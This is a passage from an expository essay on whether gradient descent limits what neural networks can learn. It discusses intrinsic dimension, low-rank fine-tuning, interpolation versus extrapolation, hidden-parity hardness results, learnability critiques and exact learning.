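The dimension seems to depend more on the problem than on the size of the network. Li and colleagues trained 20 fully connected networks on the digits. The largest had 24 times as many parameters as the smallest, but the measured dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Extra parameters mostly added redundant solutions, which may be one reason large networks are easier to train. Memorising random labels took about 250 times as many dimensions as learning the real ones.

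The number of dimensions needed also depends on how well the network suits the data. When Li and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way, the convolutional network needed 1,400 dimensions instead of 290, because its filters rely on neighbouring pixels being related. The fully connected network, which doesn't rely on this, still needed 750.

These numbers are easy to over-interpret. Matching a well-tuned network's full performance could take nearly as many dimensions as the network had parameters. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Li and colleagues could show only that a network with 1.2 million parameters needed more than 500,000 dimensions. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) adds that such estimates depend on the chosen tolerance and the optimiser, so they do not measure the true intrinsic dimension. A subspace may contain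 a solution that gradient descent fails to find.

Training needs even fewer directions if they are chosen well. *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) took them from the path of an ordinary training run and needed about a tenth as many, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, this requires training the network in the full space first. Badly chosen directions can be useless. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) looked at how small changes to a network's starting weights affect its final weights. Training amplifies the changes in some directions, shrinks them in others and leaves them almost unchanged in most. About 750 of the amplified directions, or 1,000 of the shrunken ones, were enough to train the network well. Training restricted to the directions it normally leaves almost unchanged made no progress.

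Training a large network in 750 directions is also different from training a network with 750 weights. Li and colleagues trained 1,000 small fully connected networks in the normal way. At most levels of performance, even the best of these needed more trainable parameters than the large network did in its random subspace, so the fixed weights contribute something even when they are random.

Restricting training to fewer dimensions does not make the problem convex either. The two-weight network's loss still has two minima along the line (t, t), with a hump between them.

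### Fine-tuning with very few parameters

The most extreme results come from fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task after a long period of general training, called pretraining. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the random-subspace method to language models, with the pretrained weights as θ₀. They also let the method learn how strongly to change each layer. RoBERTa-Large, a model with hundreds of millions of parameters, needed only 207 trainable numbers to reach 90% of its full fine-tuned accuracy at judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. It needed 774 for a similar task that used pairs of questions and had about 100 times as much training data.

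The 90% threshold is lenient here, because random guessing on a yes-or-no question already scores about 50%. If full fine-tuning scores 85%, the restricted model has to score only 76.5%. Still, training a few hundred numbers was clearly enough to raise accuracy well above guessing.

Aghajanyan and colleagues then pretrained a smaller version of RoBERTa from scratch and repeated the measurement every 10,000 steps. The required dimension fell during pretraining on all six tasks, although the model was not training on any of them. Easier tasks needed fewer dimensions. Across a range of existing models, larger models generally needed fewer dimensions than smaller ones. Aghajanyan and colleagues suggest that pretraining provides a framework for compressing tasks, so a better-trained model needs a shorter description of each task.

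Developers now exploit this routinely through low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights, W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + AB.

If W has d rows and k columns, A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. Training adjusts only A and B, and the rank r is usually small. For example, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries. At rank 1, A is a single column and B a single row, so LoRA trains only 8,192 numbers. Each entry of the update is then one number from A multiplied by one from B. Across the whole of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with 7.6 billion parameters, LoRA still trains about 2.5 million parameters at rank 1 and 81 million at rank 32, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026).

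Rank 1 may be enough for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards for good ones. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports work in which LoRA performed about as well as updating every parameter, even at minimal ranks. It also describes an experiment in which LoRA substantially improved the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model at a cost of about nine dollars.

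Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further with TinyLoRA, in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. The method builds the update from fixed matrices, some taken from the model's own weights and some random. It trains only a short list of coefficients, which many layers can share. With 13 trained parameters (26 bytes), Qwen2.5-7B reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems.

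How impressive this is depends on the model's score before training. In the experiment behind the headline figure, it started at 76%, so training 13 parameters added 15 points. In a second set-up, its score rose from 88.2% to 91.8%, about the same as with full fine-tuning. On six sets of harder maths problems, which left more room for improvement, the average score was 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 parameters, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with all 7.6 billion.

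The training method made a large difference. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate worked solutions, training 13 parameters raised the GSM8K score only from 76% to 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution contains a lot of irrelevant detail, such as its exact wording, and that imitation forces the model to store it. A reward based only on whether the answer is right carries at most one bit of information, but all of it concerns the task.

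Thirteen numbers are too few to store much arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the model already has the knowledge and only needs to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Several of their results fit this. Small updates helped only the larger models. With fewer than five trained parameters, a model from the Llama family barely improved, whereas Qwen, which may have seen similar problems in pretraining, gained about five points from a single parameter. They tested only mathematics, so the finding might not carry over to science or creative writing.

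The small subspace therefore depends on a large pretrained model. Fine-tuning in 13 dimensions seems mostly to select among abilities the model already has. These experiments do not show that pretraining, where language models acquire most of their abilities, could take place in a similarly small space.

### Do different models share the same directions?

Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) claim more broadly, in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, that networks with the same architecture tend to end up in the same small subspace whatever their task. They collected the weights of more than 1,200 models and looked for the directions in which each layer's weights varied most. In 500 LoRA updates for the language model Mistral-7B, each trained on a different task, 16 or fewer directions per layer captured most of the variation.

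They also tested whether the leftover variation mattered. After finding shared directions in about 500 image classifiers, they took five other classifiers and discarded the part of their weights outside a 16-dimensional subspace. Average accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.8%. They then trained a classifier by adjusting only its coefficients along shared directions, about 10,000 numbers instead of 86 million. This lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 90.1% on photographs in 100 classes, and by more on flowers, from 98.8% to 90.1%.

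Models fine-tuned from the same starting point are likely to resemble each other, so the nine image networks that Kaushik and colleagues trained independently from scratch are a better test. Keeping only the part these networks shared reduced their average accuracy on new tasks from 81.0% to 77.9%, a small drop given that there were only nine networks. Their theory assumes conditions that several of the collections don't meet, and they say it does not prove universality. They also compared only models with the same architecture, so models with a different architecture might share a different part.

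Of these results, this one best supports the critics. If training always leads to the same small region, networks may share blind spots that more data of the same kind would not remove. Kaushik and colleagues raise this possibility and ask whether researchers should look for ways to break the convergence. But a shared region can also contain very different abilities, since the 500 Mistral updates were for 500 different tasks.

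### The tiny-subspace claim

In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) trained small image classifiers in the ordinary way, with no artificial restriction on the weights, and compared the gradient with the directions in which the loss curves most steeply. For a task with ten classes, about ten directions had much higher curvature than the rest. After a short initial period, nearly all of the gradient lay in the subspace they spanned, and this subspace changed little as training continued. The same thing happened with different architectures and optimisers.

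Gur-Ari and colleagues reasoned that a small step reduces the loss by an amount that depends on the squared length of the gradient. If almost all of the gradient lies in ten directions, moving only in those ten should reduce the loss almost as fast as following the full gradient. They concluded that learning may happen in a tiny, slowly changing subspace.

*BSFA* (2025) summarises a 2024 experiment in which other researchers tested this. They trained networks normally until the gradient lined up with the steep directions, then removed part of each step. When they kept only the steep part, the loss stopped falling, but when they kept only the small remainder, training went on as well as before. The networks still had more to learn when this change was made, as one of them was classifying only about 53% of its training images correctly.

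This can happen in a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Suppose the loss is ½(1000x² + y²) and the weights are at x = 0.01 and y = 1. The gradient is (10, 1), so 99% of its squared length points across the valley. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss and y contributes 0.5, so setting x to zero would leave over 90% of the loss. The noise in stochastic gradient descent keeps pushing x away from zero, so the gradient keeps its large component across the valley. The researchers found that the alignment with the steep directions disappeared when they used exact gradients and small steps.

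Later experiments support this. *BSFA* found that changing the step size in the flatter directions markedly affected training speed, whereas changing it in the steep directions had little effect on speed and more on stability. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) left out the steep directions from the start of training. The network often did as well as with normal training, or better, but at larger learning rates the loss frequently diverged early. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) found the same split when several computers trained copies of a network and periodically combined their results.

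Gur-Ari and colleagues' measurements hold up, but most of the learning happens outside the gradient's main directions. Removing ten directions from a space of 199,210 leaves 199,200, but the successful path through them might still fit into a few dozen or a few hundred dimensions. The random-subspace experiments suggest that for some tasks it could.

### Do few dimensions mean little ability?

Even if training used only a handful of dimensions, it would not follow that the trained system could do little.

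A classifier with a single parameter, a, shows why. It answers "yes" to a number x if sin(ax) is positive and "no" if it is negative. If the desired answers for the inputs 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 are no, yes and no, then a = 1011π works, because sin(101.1π) is negative, sin(10.11π) is positive and sin(1.011π) is negative. A suitable a exists for any number of inputs of this form and any desired answers. It is π times a sum that starts with 1 and includes 10 if the answer for 0.1 is no, 100 if the answer for 0.01 is no, and so on.

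Learning theorists measure this kind of flexibility by the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have three parameters and a VC dimension of 3. The sine family has an infinite VC dimension with only one parameter, so the number of parameters puts no general limit on what a family of models can express.

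The trick works only if *a* has unlimited digits. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 values, so it can select at most 65,536 classifiers, which is too few to label 17 points in every possible way. The number of bits is a better measure of how much training can write into a model. Morris and colleagues' 13 parameters amount to 208 bits.

A small number of bits can even be an advantage, because it allows a tighter guarantee on new cases. If training chooses one of H possible models using n independent examples, then, with 95% probability, its error rate on new cases is at most √((ln H + ln 20)/2n) above its error rate in training. For 208 bits and the 7,500 training problems in GSM8K, this is about 10 percentage points. For all 7.6 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the formula gives a number in the thousands, which guarantees nothing, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. *Non-vacuous Generalization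 Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to make an update small enough for a useful guarantee. The guarantee assumes that the pretrained model did not already depend on the training problems, which is doubtful if its pretraining data included similar ones.

Like the lookup table in the previous section, the sine family can fit any labels on its chosen points without giving any reason to trust its answer on a new point. Whether a fit gives such a reason depends on which functions the few adjustable numbers select between. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, each setting of the 13 numbers selects a complete language model with 7.6 billion parameters.

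The width of a layer is also a weaker limit than it seems. A layer with 200 units can represent only 200 features if their directions must all be at right angles to each other. If a little interference between features is acceptable, it can represent more than 200, which researchers call superposition.

Three features fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. To read off a feature, the network takes the dot product of the layer's state with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, the dot products are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves exactly the right result. If two features are active, each gives ½ and the third gives zero after the ReLU, so the output still identifies the active pair. If all three are active, they cancel out and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works well as long as few features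 are active at once, which is plausible for most concepts, since a sentence about cooking, for example, probably doesn't involve tax law.

A 1,000-dimensional space has room for more than 20,000 directions with a dot product below 0.2 between any two. For any fixed limit above zero, the number of such directions grows exponentially with the dimension. A layer's width still matters because it limits how many features the layer can keep apart at once.

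### Does deep learning only interpolate?

Chollet argues more carefully that low-dimensional data leads to limited ability. In Deep Learning with Python, he claims that deep networks generalise by interpolating on a manifold. Training fits a smooth surface to the data, and the network handles a new case according to its position between familiar ones. A model trained on pet photographs can handle a new camera angle or new lighting because the training pictures vary widely in both. If a new case varies in a way the learned surface doesn't capture, the output soon stops making sense.

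He calls this local generalisation, and contrasts it with people's ability to handle situations for which they have little or no data. His example is landing a rocket on the Moon. A deep network would need a dense sample of possible launches, perhaps millions of trials, whereas people can work out the answer from physics and succeed in a few attempts. He does not think larger networks would solve the problem, and would instead add a search over programs.

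*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) appears to contradict him. It defines interpolation using the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex shape containing all the points. In a plane, this is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. Predicting the label of a new point is interpolation if the point lies inside the hull, where it is a weighted average of training points, and extrapolation if it lies outside.

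Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points drawn at random from a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point will almost certainly fall outside the convex hull of the training points unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points, and an ordinary photograph has thousands of dimensions.

They also checked this on real images, including inside a trained network, where the data might be better organised. The network represents each picture with 512 numbers, and they picked some of these at random. With 10 of the numbers, at least 90% of the test images in each of three collections were inside the hull of the training images. With 30, the share dropped to 14% for handwritten digits and to 1% or less for the two collections of photographs.

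*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used the same definition and concluded that generalising on data of high intrinsic dimension requires extrapolation. Balestriero and colleagues go further and find that a low intrinsic dimension doesn't remove the need to extrapolate. That need depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the data, which can be high even when the data lie on a one-dimensional curve.

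A circle shows that the two sides are using the word differently. Suppose the training data are ten points on a circle. Their convex hull is a polygon with ten corners, and any other point on the circle is outside it. By Balestriero and colleagues' definition, predicting there is extrapolation. But the new point is also between two neighbours on the circle, so for Chollet it is interpolation on the manifold. The same happens with photographs of a cup on a turntable. Averaging the pixels of two views produces a double exposure, whereas the view from halfway between them is an ordinary photograph that lies between the two on the manifold. (Machine learning has a third usage as well, in which a model "interpolates" if it fits its training data perfectly.)

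Balestriero and colleagues therefore refute the idea that networks succeed by averaging their training examples, but they do not refute Chollet's claim. Their test images also came from the same collections as the training images, so the networks' success on them is little evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar situations. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise finds that test images lie outside the training hull but that the extent of extrapolation is limited. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being inside or outside the hull is a poor guide to how well a model generalises.

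Chollet's claim has a different weakness. Nobody can draw the manifold that a large network has learned, so if a model solves a strange problem, one can always say that the problem was on the manifold. The claim also leaves open how far interpolation can reach. Chollet describes a language model as a store of knowledge and small programs that can blend any two of its entries, such as sorting a list and talking like a pirate. Blends of many entries could cover an enormous range of tasks, including many that nobody has written down.

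The Moon landing is also an uneven comparison, because the engineers start with centuries of recorded physics and the network starts with only launches. A fairer test would give both the same background and then change something that was constant throughout the training data. This is straightforward for a small network trained on pet photographs, but harder for a model trained on much of the internet, because it is hard even to establish what was constant in its data.

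## What does theory say gradient descent cannot learn?

Several results in learning theory might prove that gradient-based learning is limited in principle. Some apply only to gradient descent. Others apply to every possible learner, including people, so they cannot explain why machines would fall short of human intelligence.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem is the broadest candidate for a limit on what gradient descent can learn. A learning algorithm tries to discover a target function, which gives the correct label for every input. According to the theorem, all learning algorithms have the same average accuracy on unseen inputs when every possible target function counts equally.

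For example, there are 2⁸, or 256, possible target functions that label each of the eight three-bit strings "yes" or "no". Suppose a learner sees the correct labels for six strings and has to predict the other two. Four functions fit what it has seen, one for each way of labelling the last two strings. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both labels right for one of these functions, one label right for two of them, and neither right for the fourth. On average it gets half of its predictions right, as it would by tossing a coin. A learner that always predicts the opposite of what the pattern suggests does just as well.

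The theorem therefore applies to people as much as to gradient descent. But it depends on weighting all functions equally, and almost all of them have no pattern. With inputs of 30 bits, a target function is a list of about a billion labels, so there are about 2^1,000,000,000 functions. Programs of up to a million bits can compute only about 2^1,000,000 of them, a tiny fraction. Nearly all the others have no description much shorter than the full list of labels, and nobody could learn them from experience.

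The tasks that people and machines face come from the small, structured remainder. In photographs, for instance, neighbouring pixels are related. A learner whose inductive bias fits this structure can do much better than average on real photographs, but it does worse on targets that never occur. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that whether induction works is a contingent fact about the universe. Anyone who argues that it must fail in ours needs evidence about our universe.

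In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) applies the no-free-lunch theorem to general intelligence. He argues that "general learning" has no meaning independent of the tasks, so a claim that a system is an AGI is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, how to score them and what resources the system may use. To prove his first theorem, he considers a system that does well on one task and badly on another. The system can meet the standard for AGI in a world that contains only the first task, but it fails in a world that contains only the second.

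Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as an AGI. His proof replaces part of the mix with a task that the system fails. But if the standard for AGI allows failure on 5% of tasks, the theorem as he states it requires replacing more than 5% of the mix, which is not arbitrarily small.

He accepts that people are not general in this sense either, because human abilities reflect a narrow range of tasks. His theorems are a good reason to ask which tasks "general" covers, but they give no reason to expect gradient descent to fall short of human abilities.

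### Learning a hidden parity

Gradient descent does far worse than another algorithm on one well-studied problem. Each input is a string of n random bits, and a hidden subset of the n positions determines its label. The label, called the parity of the subset, is 1 if those positions contain an even number of ones and −1 if they contain an odd number. For example, if the subset is positions 1 and 3, the string 110 has the label −1, because those positions contain one 1. The learner sees labelled strings and has to label new ones.

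Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the subset quickly. Let s₁ be 1 if position 1 belongs to the subset and 0 if it does not, and so on. Each example then gives one equation. Suppose the label shows an odd number for 110, an odd number for 011 and an even number for 111:

s₁ + s₂ is odd

s₂ + s₃ is odd

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even.

Subtracting the first line from the third shows that s₃ is odd, so it must be 1. Then s₂ is 0 and s₁ is 1, and the hidden subset is positions 1 and 3. In general, n unknowns require n independent equations. Random examples are sometimes redundant, but with ten extra ones, the chance of having too few independent equations is less than one in a thousand. So 40 examples are almost always enough for n = 30, and a computer can do the arithmetic in a fraction of a second.

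Gradient descent struggles because different parities are uncorrelated. For any two different subsets, some position belongs to only one of them, and flipping the bit there changes one parity but not the other. All possible strings can therefore be paired so that the two parities agree on one string in each pair and disagree on the other, which means they agree exactly half the time. A guess that is right about 29 of the 30 positions therefore predicts the label no better than chance, and a learner that improves its guess a little gets no sign that it is closer to the right subset.

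The same fact limits the gradient. Let p(x) be the network's output for the string x, y(x) the label, and half of (p(x) − y(x))² the loss. For a single weight, the gradient is the average over all strings of

(p(x) − y(x)) · g(x),

where g(x) is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. This splits into the average of p(x)g(x), which is the same whatever the hidden subset is, and the average of y(x)g(x), which is the only part that carries information about the subset.

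Bessel's inequality limits how large that second part can be. It extends Pythagoras's theorem: the squared length of an arrow is at least the sum of its squared components along any set of perpendicular directions. Here, uncorrelated functions play the role of perpendicular directions. There is one parity for each of the 2ⁿ subsets, so the squared averages of y(x)g(x), added up over all 2ⁿ parities, come to at most the average of g(x)². For a randomly chosen subset, the expected squared signal is therefore at most

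(average of g(x)²) / 2ⁿ.

At n = 30, this is about a billionth of the average of g(x)². The argument works for any function g, so it also applies to deeper or wider networks.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved this bound for the whole gradient and for several common losses. They also trained networks with one hidden layer of 10n ReLUs, which is enough to represent every parity. Learning became harder as n increased, and at around n = 30 accuracy stayed at chance level for as long as it was reasonable to train. They attribute this to the gradient containing too little information about the target, rather than to local minima or saddle points.

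Even a tiny signal might be enough with an exact gradient and unlimited precision, so the formal impossibility result assumes small errors in the gradient, which are unavoidable in practice. Estimating the gradient from m random examples adds sampling noise of about 1/√m. On the same scale, the typical signal at n = 30 is 1/√(2³⁰), or about one part in 33,000. Reducing the noise to the size of the signal takes about a billion examples per step, as many as there are possible strings.

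The difficulty also depends on the subset being secret. A suitable network can learn parity over all n bits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also report similarly uninformative gradients when the label is a periodic function, such as a sine wave, of a weighted sum of the inputs.

### Learning from averages

The obstacle affects any method that learns only from averages. In statistical query learning, a framework from the computer scientist Michael Kearns, the learner chooses a function of an input and its label and receives the function's average value, accurate to within a fixed tolerance. One such average is the share of examples with a one in position 1 and an odd parity. The learner never receives individual examples. A gradient is also an average, so gradient descent with slightly inaccurate gradients is a statistical query method.

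Suppose every query is answered with the value it would have if the labels were coin flips. If the query takes values between −1 and 1 and the tolerance is τ, Bessel's inequality implies that this answer is acceptable for all but at most 1/τ² parities, so each query rules out at most 1/τ² subsets. With a tolerance of 0.001, that is a million. For n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ subsets, so ruling out all the wrong ones takes at least about 10²⁴ queries.

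Gaussian elimination avoids this limit because it works with individual examples and combines them exactly. But it fails if a small share of the labels are wrong, because the equations then contradict one another. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, note that noisy labels can make parities hard to learn for any algorithm. The gap between gradient descent and the best known methods is therefore widest when the data contain no errors, which is rare outside mathematics and computing.

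Another limit on parity learning applies to people too. In a 2016 theorem cited by Abbe and Sandon, Raz proved that any learner needs either memory that grows with the square of n or a number of examples that grows exponentially with n. For n = 30, storing 30 equations takes almost 1,000 bits. Few people could hold that in their heads, although it fits easily on a sheet of paper.

Someone who solves the problem on paper suspects a parity, writes down equations and applies a long-established mathematical method, rather than gradually adjusting to averages. A trained network that can write and run a program could do the same. The statistical query bound limits what training on parity examples can put into the weights, but it does not cover everything the trained system might do with examples in its input.

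### A network that can emulate any learner

In their other main result, Abbe and Sandon prove that stochastic gradient descent can learn any efficiently learnable problem, including parity, if it is given a suitable network. A problem is efficiently learnable if some algorithm can learn it with a number of examples and computing steps that grow no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. The network's size is limited in the same way, and training brings it to almost the same accuracy as that algorithm.

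Abbe and Sandon's proof builds a kind of computer inside the network. Some parts carry out fixed computations and are designed so that training leaves them unchanged. Other parts act as memory. When an example arrives, the gradient step writes information into the memory by changing particular weights by controlled amounts. Training can then run whatever learning algorithm the designer has built in. For parities, that algorithm could store the examples and solve the equations they define. The weights do not change when the network already predicts an example correctly, so the memory would record a biased sample. They correct for this by adding random bits to the inputs.

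The construction makes strong assumptions. The starting weights have to be designed rather than random, although the designer does not need to know the target function. Training has to use one example per step, and any noise in the updates has to be small. The construction works mostly because of how the starting weights are designed, and Abbe and Sandon acknowledge that there may be no practical reason to train a network this way.

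The theorem limits what a sceptic can prove. To show that stochastic gradient descent cannot learn something that another efficient algorithm can, a sceptic has to make further assumptions about the starting weights, the batch size or the precision of the updates. If an efficient algorithm could simulate how people learn from examples, stochastic gradient descent could also learn whatever people learn that way, at least for yes-or-no questions about independent examples. There could then be no general limit that keeps the method below human ability.

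Using one example at a time is essential to the construction, because averaging over many examples destroys the details that the memory needs. Abbe and Sandon prove that gradient descent on the full average fails to learn parities in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, even if the noise in each step is exponentially small and whatever the starting weights. They also give a more general bound that shows how the batch size matters:

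accuracy ≤ ½ + (J/σ) · (1/m + C)^¼.

Here m is the number of examples in a batch, and σ is the size of the noise added to each weight at each step. J is the total length of the steps that the network would take if the labels were coin flips. C is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen target functions, which is 2⁻ⁿ for parities. With enormous batches, the last factor is close to zero, and the bound keeps accuracy near 50%. With a batch of one, that factor is at least 1, so the bound generally rules out nothing. Even with a million examples per batch, the factor is about 0.03, and the bound rules out nothing once J is more than about 16 times σ.

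Ordinary training starts from random weights and uses batches of moderate size, so neither the theorem guaranteeing success nor the one guaranteeing failure applies directly. Experiments by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that it fails on hidden parities much as full gradient descent would.

### Sparse parities

The problem is much easier when the hidden subset is small. With 30 positions there are about a billion subsets, but only 4,060 of them contain exactly three positions. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on such sparse parities, with up to 30 positions and hidden subsets of two to four. The networks ranged from a single unit with a sine-wave response to networks with 1,000 hidden units. For every combination of network, batch size, starting distribution and loss in their main tests, at least one learning rate reached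 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the random trials. Small transformers, the kind of network behind language models, also succeeded if the batches were large enough.

For a hidden subset of size k, the number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k. Statistical query methods need on the order of nᵏ queries, so ordinary training came fairly close to the limit for any method based on averages. The growth became steeper for larger n, and if k increases along with n, the number of steps is exponential again.

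In most runs, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing for a long time and then shot up. Barak and colleagues' analysis shows that the gradient slightly favours the relevant positions from the start. The corresponding weights gradually pull ahead of the others, but this progress is not visible in the loss or accuracy until near the end. The evidence is against the network having found the answer by luck. A random search would succeed almost immediately in some runs, but they saw no early successes in a million trials of one set-up. The time to success also depended much more on the starting weights than on which examples the network saw.

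A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a network has reached the limit of what it can learn. The two-weight network near its saddle point was a much smaller example.

Fixed features are also a handicap in learning sparse parities. Barak and colleagues note that, at the network sizes they studied, no fixed kernel can fit all sparse parities well. A network of that size has to learn which positions matter, and the networks they trained did learn this.

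Most researchers believe that if the labels contain even a little noise, every algorithm needs a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k. Several cryptographic schemes rely on this conjecture. If it is true, no other method, human or artificial, could do dramatically better than gradient descent on noisy sparse parities.

### Teaching the intermediate steps

Parity also becomes learnable if the network is trained on intermediate answers as well as the final one. For each string of 30 bits, a teacher can supply a running label that shows, after every position, whether the number of 1s in the relevant subset so far is even or odd. To predict the label at position 12 from the one at position 11, the network only has to learn whether position 12 belongs to the subset. If it does not, the two labels are always the same. If it does, they differ whenever the bit is a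 1, which is half the time. The network now has to make 30 easy two-way choices, each with a strong gradient signal, instead of a single choice among a billion possible subsets.

Much of the solution here comes from the teacher. Each change in the running label reveals one of the hidden positions, and only someone who already knows the subset can provide that label.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested a version in which the teacher provides less information. Each example consisted of several small images, each containing a straight line that sloped up or down. The label was the parity of the number of downward-sloping lines. One part of the network scored each image separately and another combined the scores. With only the final label, the network learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When they added a label for the slope of each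 line, it reached a good solution within 2,500 steps.

Each part of the task was easy on its own, and the network could represent the full solution, but gradient descent failed to learn both parts at once from a single bit of feedback. This limit applies to a particular kind of data, and richer data removed it. Text written by people contains many worked solutions and explanations, and language models can also write out their own intermediate steps when they answer a question.

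### Is it intractable to learn human behaviour?

In 2024, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that building AI with human-like cognition by learning from data is computationally intractable, meaning the computation required grows impossibly fast with the size of the problem. Their argument covers every way of learning from data, so if it were right, replacing gradient descent with a better one would not help.

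Guerzhoy's reply describes the argument in detail. Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. She wants a program, no longer than some fixed length, that responds to situations as a person might. The standard is very low, since the program only has to beat random choice by a margin that does not shrink too quickly as situations become more complex. If 10 out of 1,000 possible responses to a situation would be human-like, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning, and they call their theorem that it is intractable the Ingenia Theorem.

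The proof starts from a problem that complexity theorists already know to be intractable. A computer receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no labels and is guaranteed that either some short, fast program predicts the labels perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. It has to decide which is true. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on these examples and decide by checking whether the resulting program clearly beat chance. Her method would therefore solve the intractable problem quickly, which should be impossible.

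Guerzhoy objects that the examples in the last step need not have anything to do with human behaviour. Dr Ingenia needs a method that works on data from people, whereas the proof shows only that no fast method works on every source from which a computer can efficiently draw examples. Human behaviour and the situations people meet are highly structured. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves, which rules out most conceivable sources.

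He supports this by applying the proof to other tasks. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", every step still applies, and we seem to have proved that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, even though neural networks do learn to classify them. The same steps would even show that a computer cannot learn whether an image is brighter or darker than a fixed threshold.

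The difficulty of a general problem doesn't show that a particular case of it is hard, which has to be shown separately. For example, no fast method is known for deciding whether an arbitrary list of logical conditions can all be true together, but there is a fast method if each condition mentions at most two variables.

Van Rooij and colleagues could try to repair the proof by finding a human behaviour that really is impossible to learn. People can follow complicated procedures, perhaps including ones that scramble their input as thoroughly as a cipher. But they generally do this with pen and paper, and learning may become much easier if the data include what they write or computer code for the same procedure. Leaving these out would make the task harder, but Guerzhoy compares that to predicting messages encrypted with a secret random key. This is clearly impossible, and nobody would take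 failure at it as a sign of limited intelligence.

Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as he presents it. The long-known result that no efficient method can learn every efficiently computable function still stands, and it applies to people too. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Nobody has a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, so nobody can yet prove whether it is learnable. We may also never find an inductive bias that suits it.

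### Exact learning

Ordinary training aims for a low average error on cases like those in the data. In *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025), György, Lattimore and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a stricter standard, exact learning, which requires the right answer for every valid input, however rare. They argue that general intelligence needs reliable deduction, and that good average performance is not enough because one false step can ruin a deduction. They believe exact learning is possible, but think researchers will have to aim for it directly.

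The first results apply to every learner. Suppose two rules agree on almost all inputs and differ on a random input with probability p. If a learner sees fewer than 1/(2p) random examples, then for at least one of the two rules, it has at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify that rule when it is correct. This is because the examples may all come from inputs on which the rules agree, in which case the data are the same under both.

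For example, suppose the input is a pair of 20-bit numbers. One rule answers "yes" if the first number is larger than the second, and the other answers "yes" if it is larger or equal. The rules differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in a million random pairs, so the theorem requires about half a million examples. A person who saw only random pairs would also need about that many, but a teacher could show them which rule is correct with one labelled pair of equal numbers or the words "or equal". György and colleagues prove that for any linear rule of this kind on d-bit inputs, at most 2d + 2 well-chosen examples can teach the rule exactly to one standard type of learner. The input here has 40 bits, so 82 well-chosen examples are enough.

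A second result covers learners with certain symmetries. If we swap the two numbers in every pair and reverse every label, the rule "larger or equal" turns into the rule "larger". A standard fully connected network with random starting weights treats all input positions alike and both labels alike. It therefore learns either rule equally well, and it needs about as many random examples to identify the right one. A similar argument applies to transformers. The limit comes from the learner's symmetry, so it would apply equally to a network trained without gradients. A learner already biased towards the right kind of rule can avoid the limit, but it will be worse at something else.

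The part of the paper specifically about gradient descent concerns speed. György and colleagues trained a linear classifier to compare two numbers, on a small set of examples chosen so that training would eventually produce an exactly correct rule. They simulated gradient descent with infinitely small steps and the cross-entropy loss, and recorded when the classifier became correct on every possible pair. They had to plot the results on an exponential time scale.

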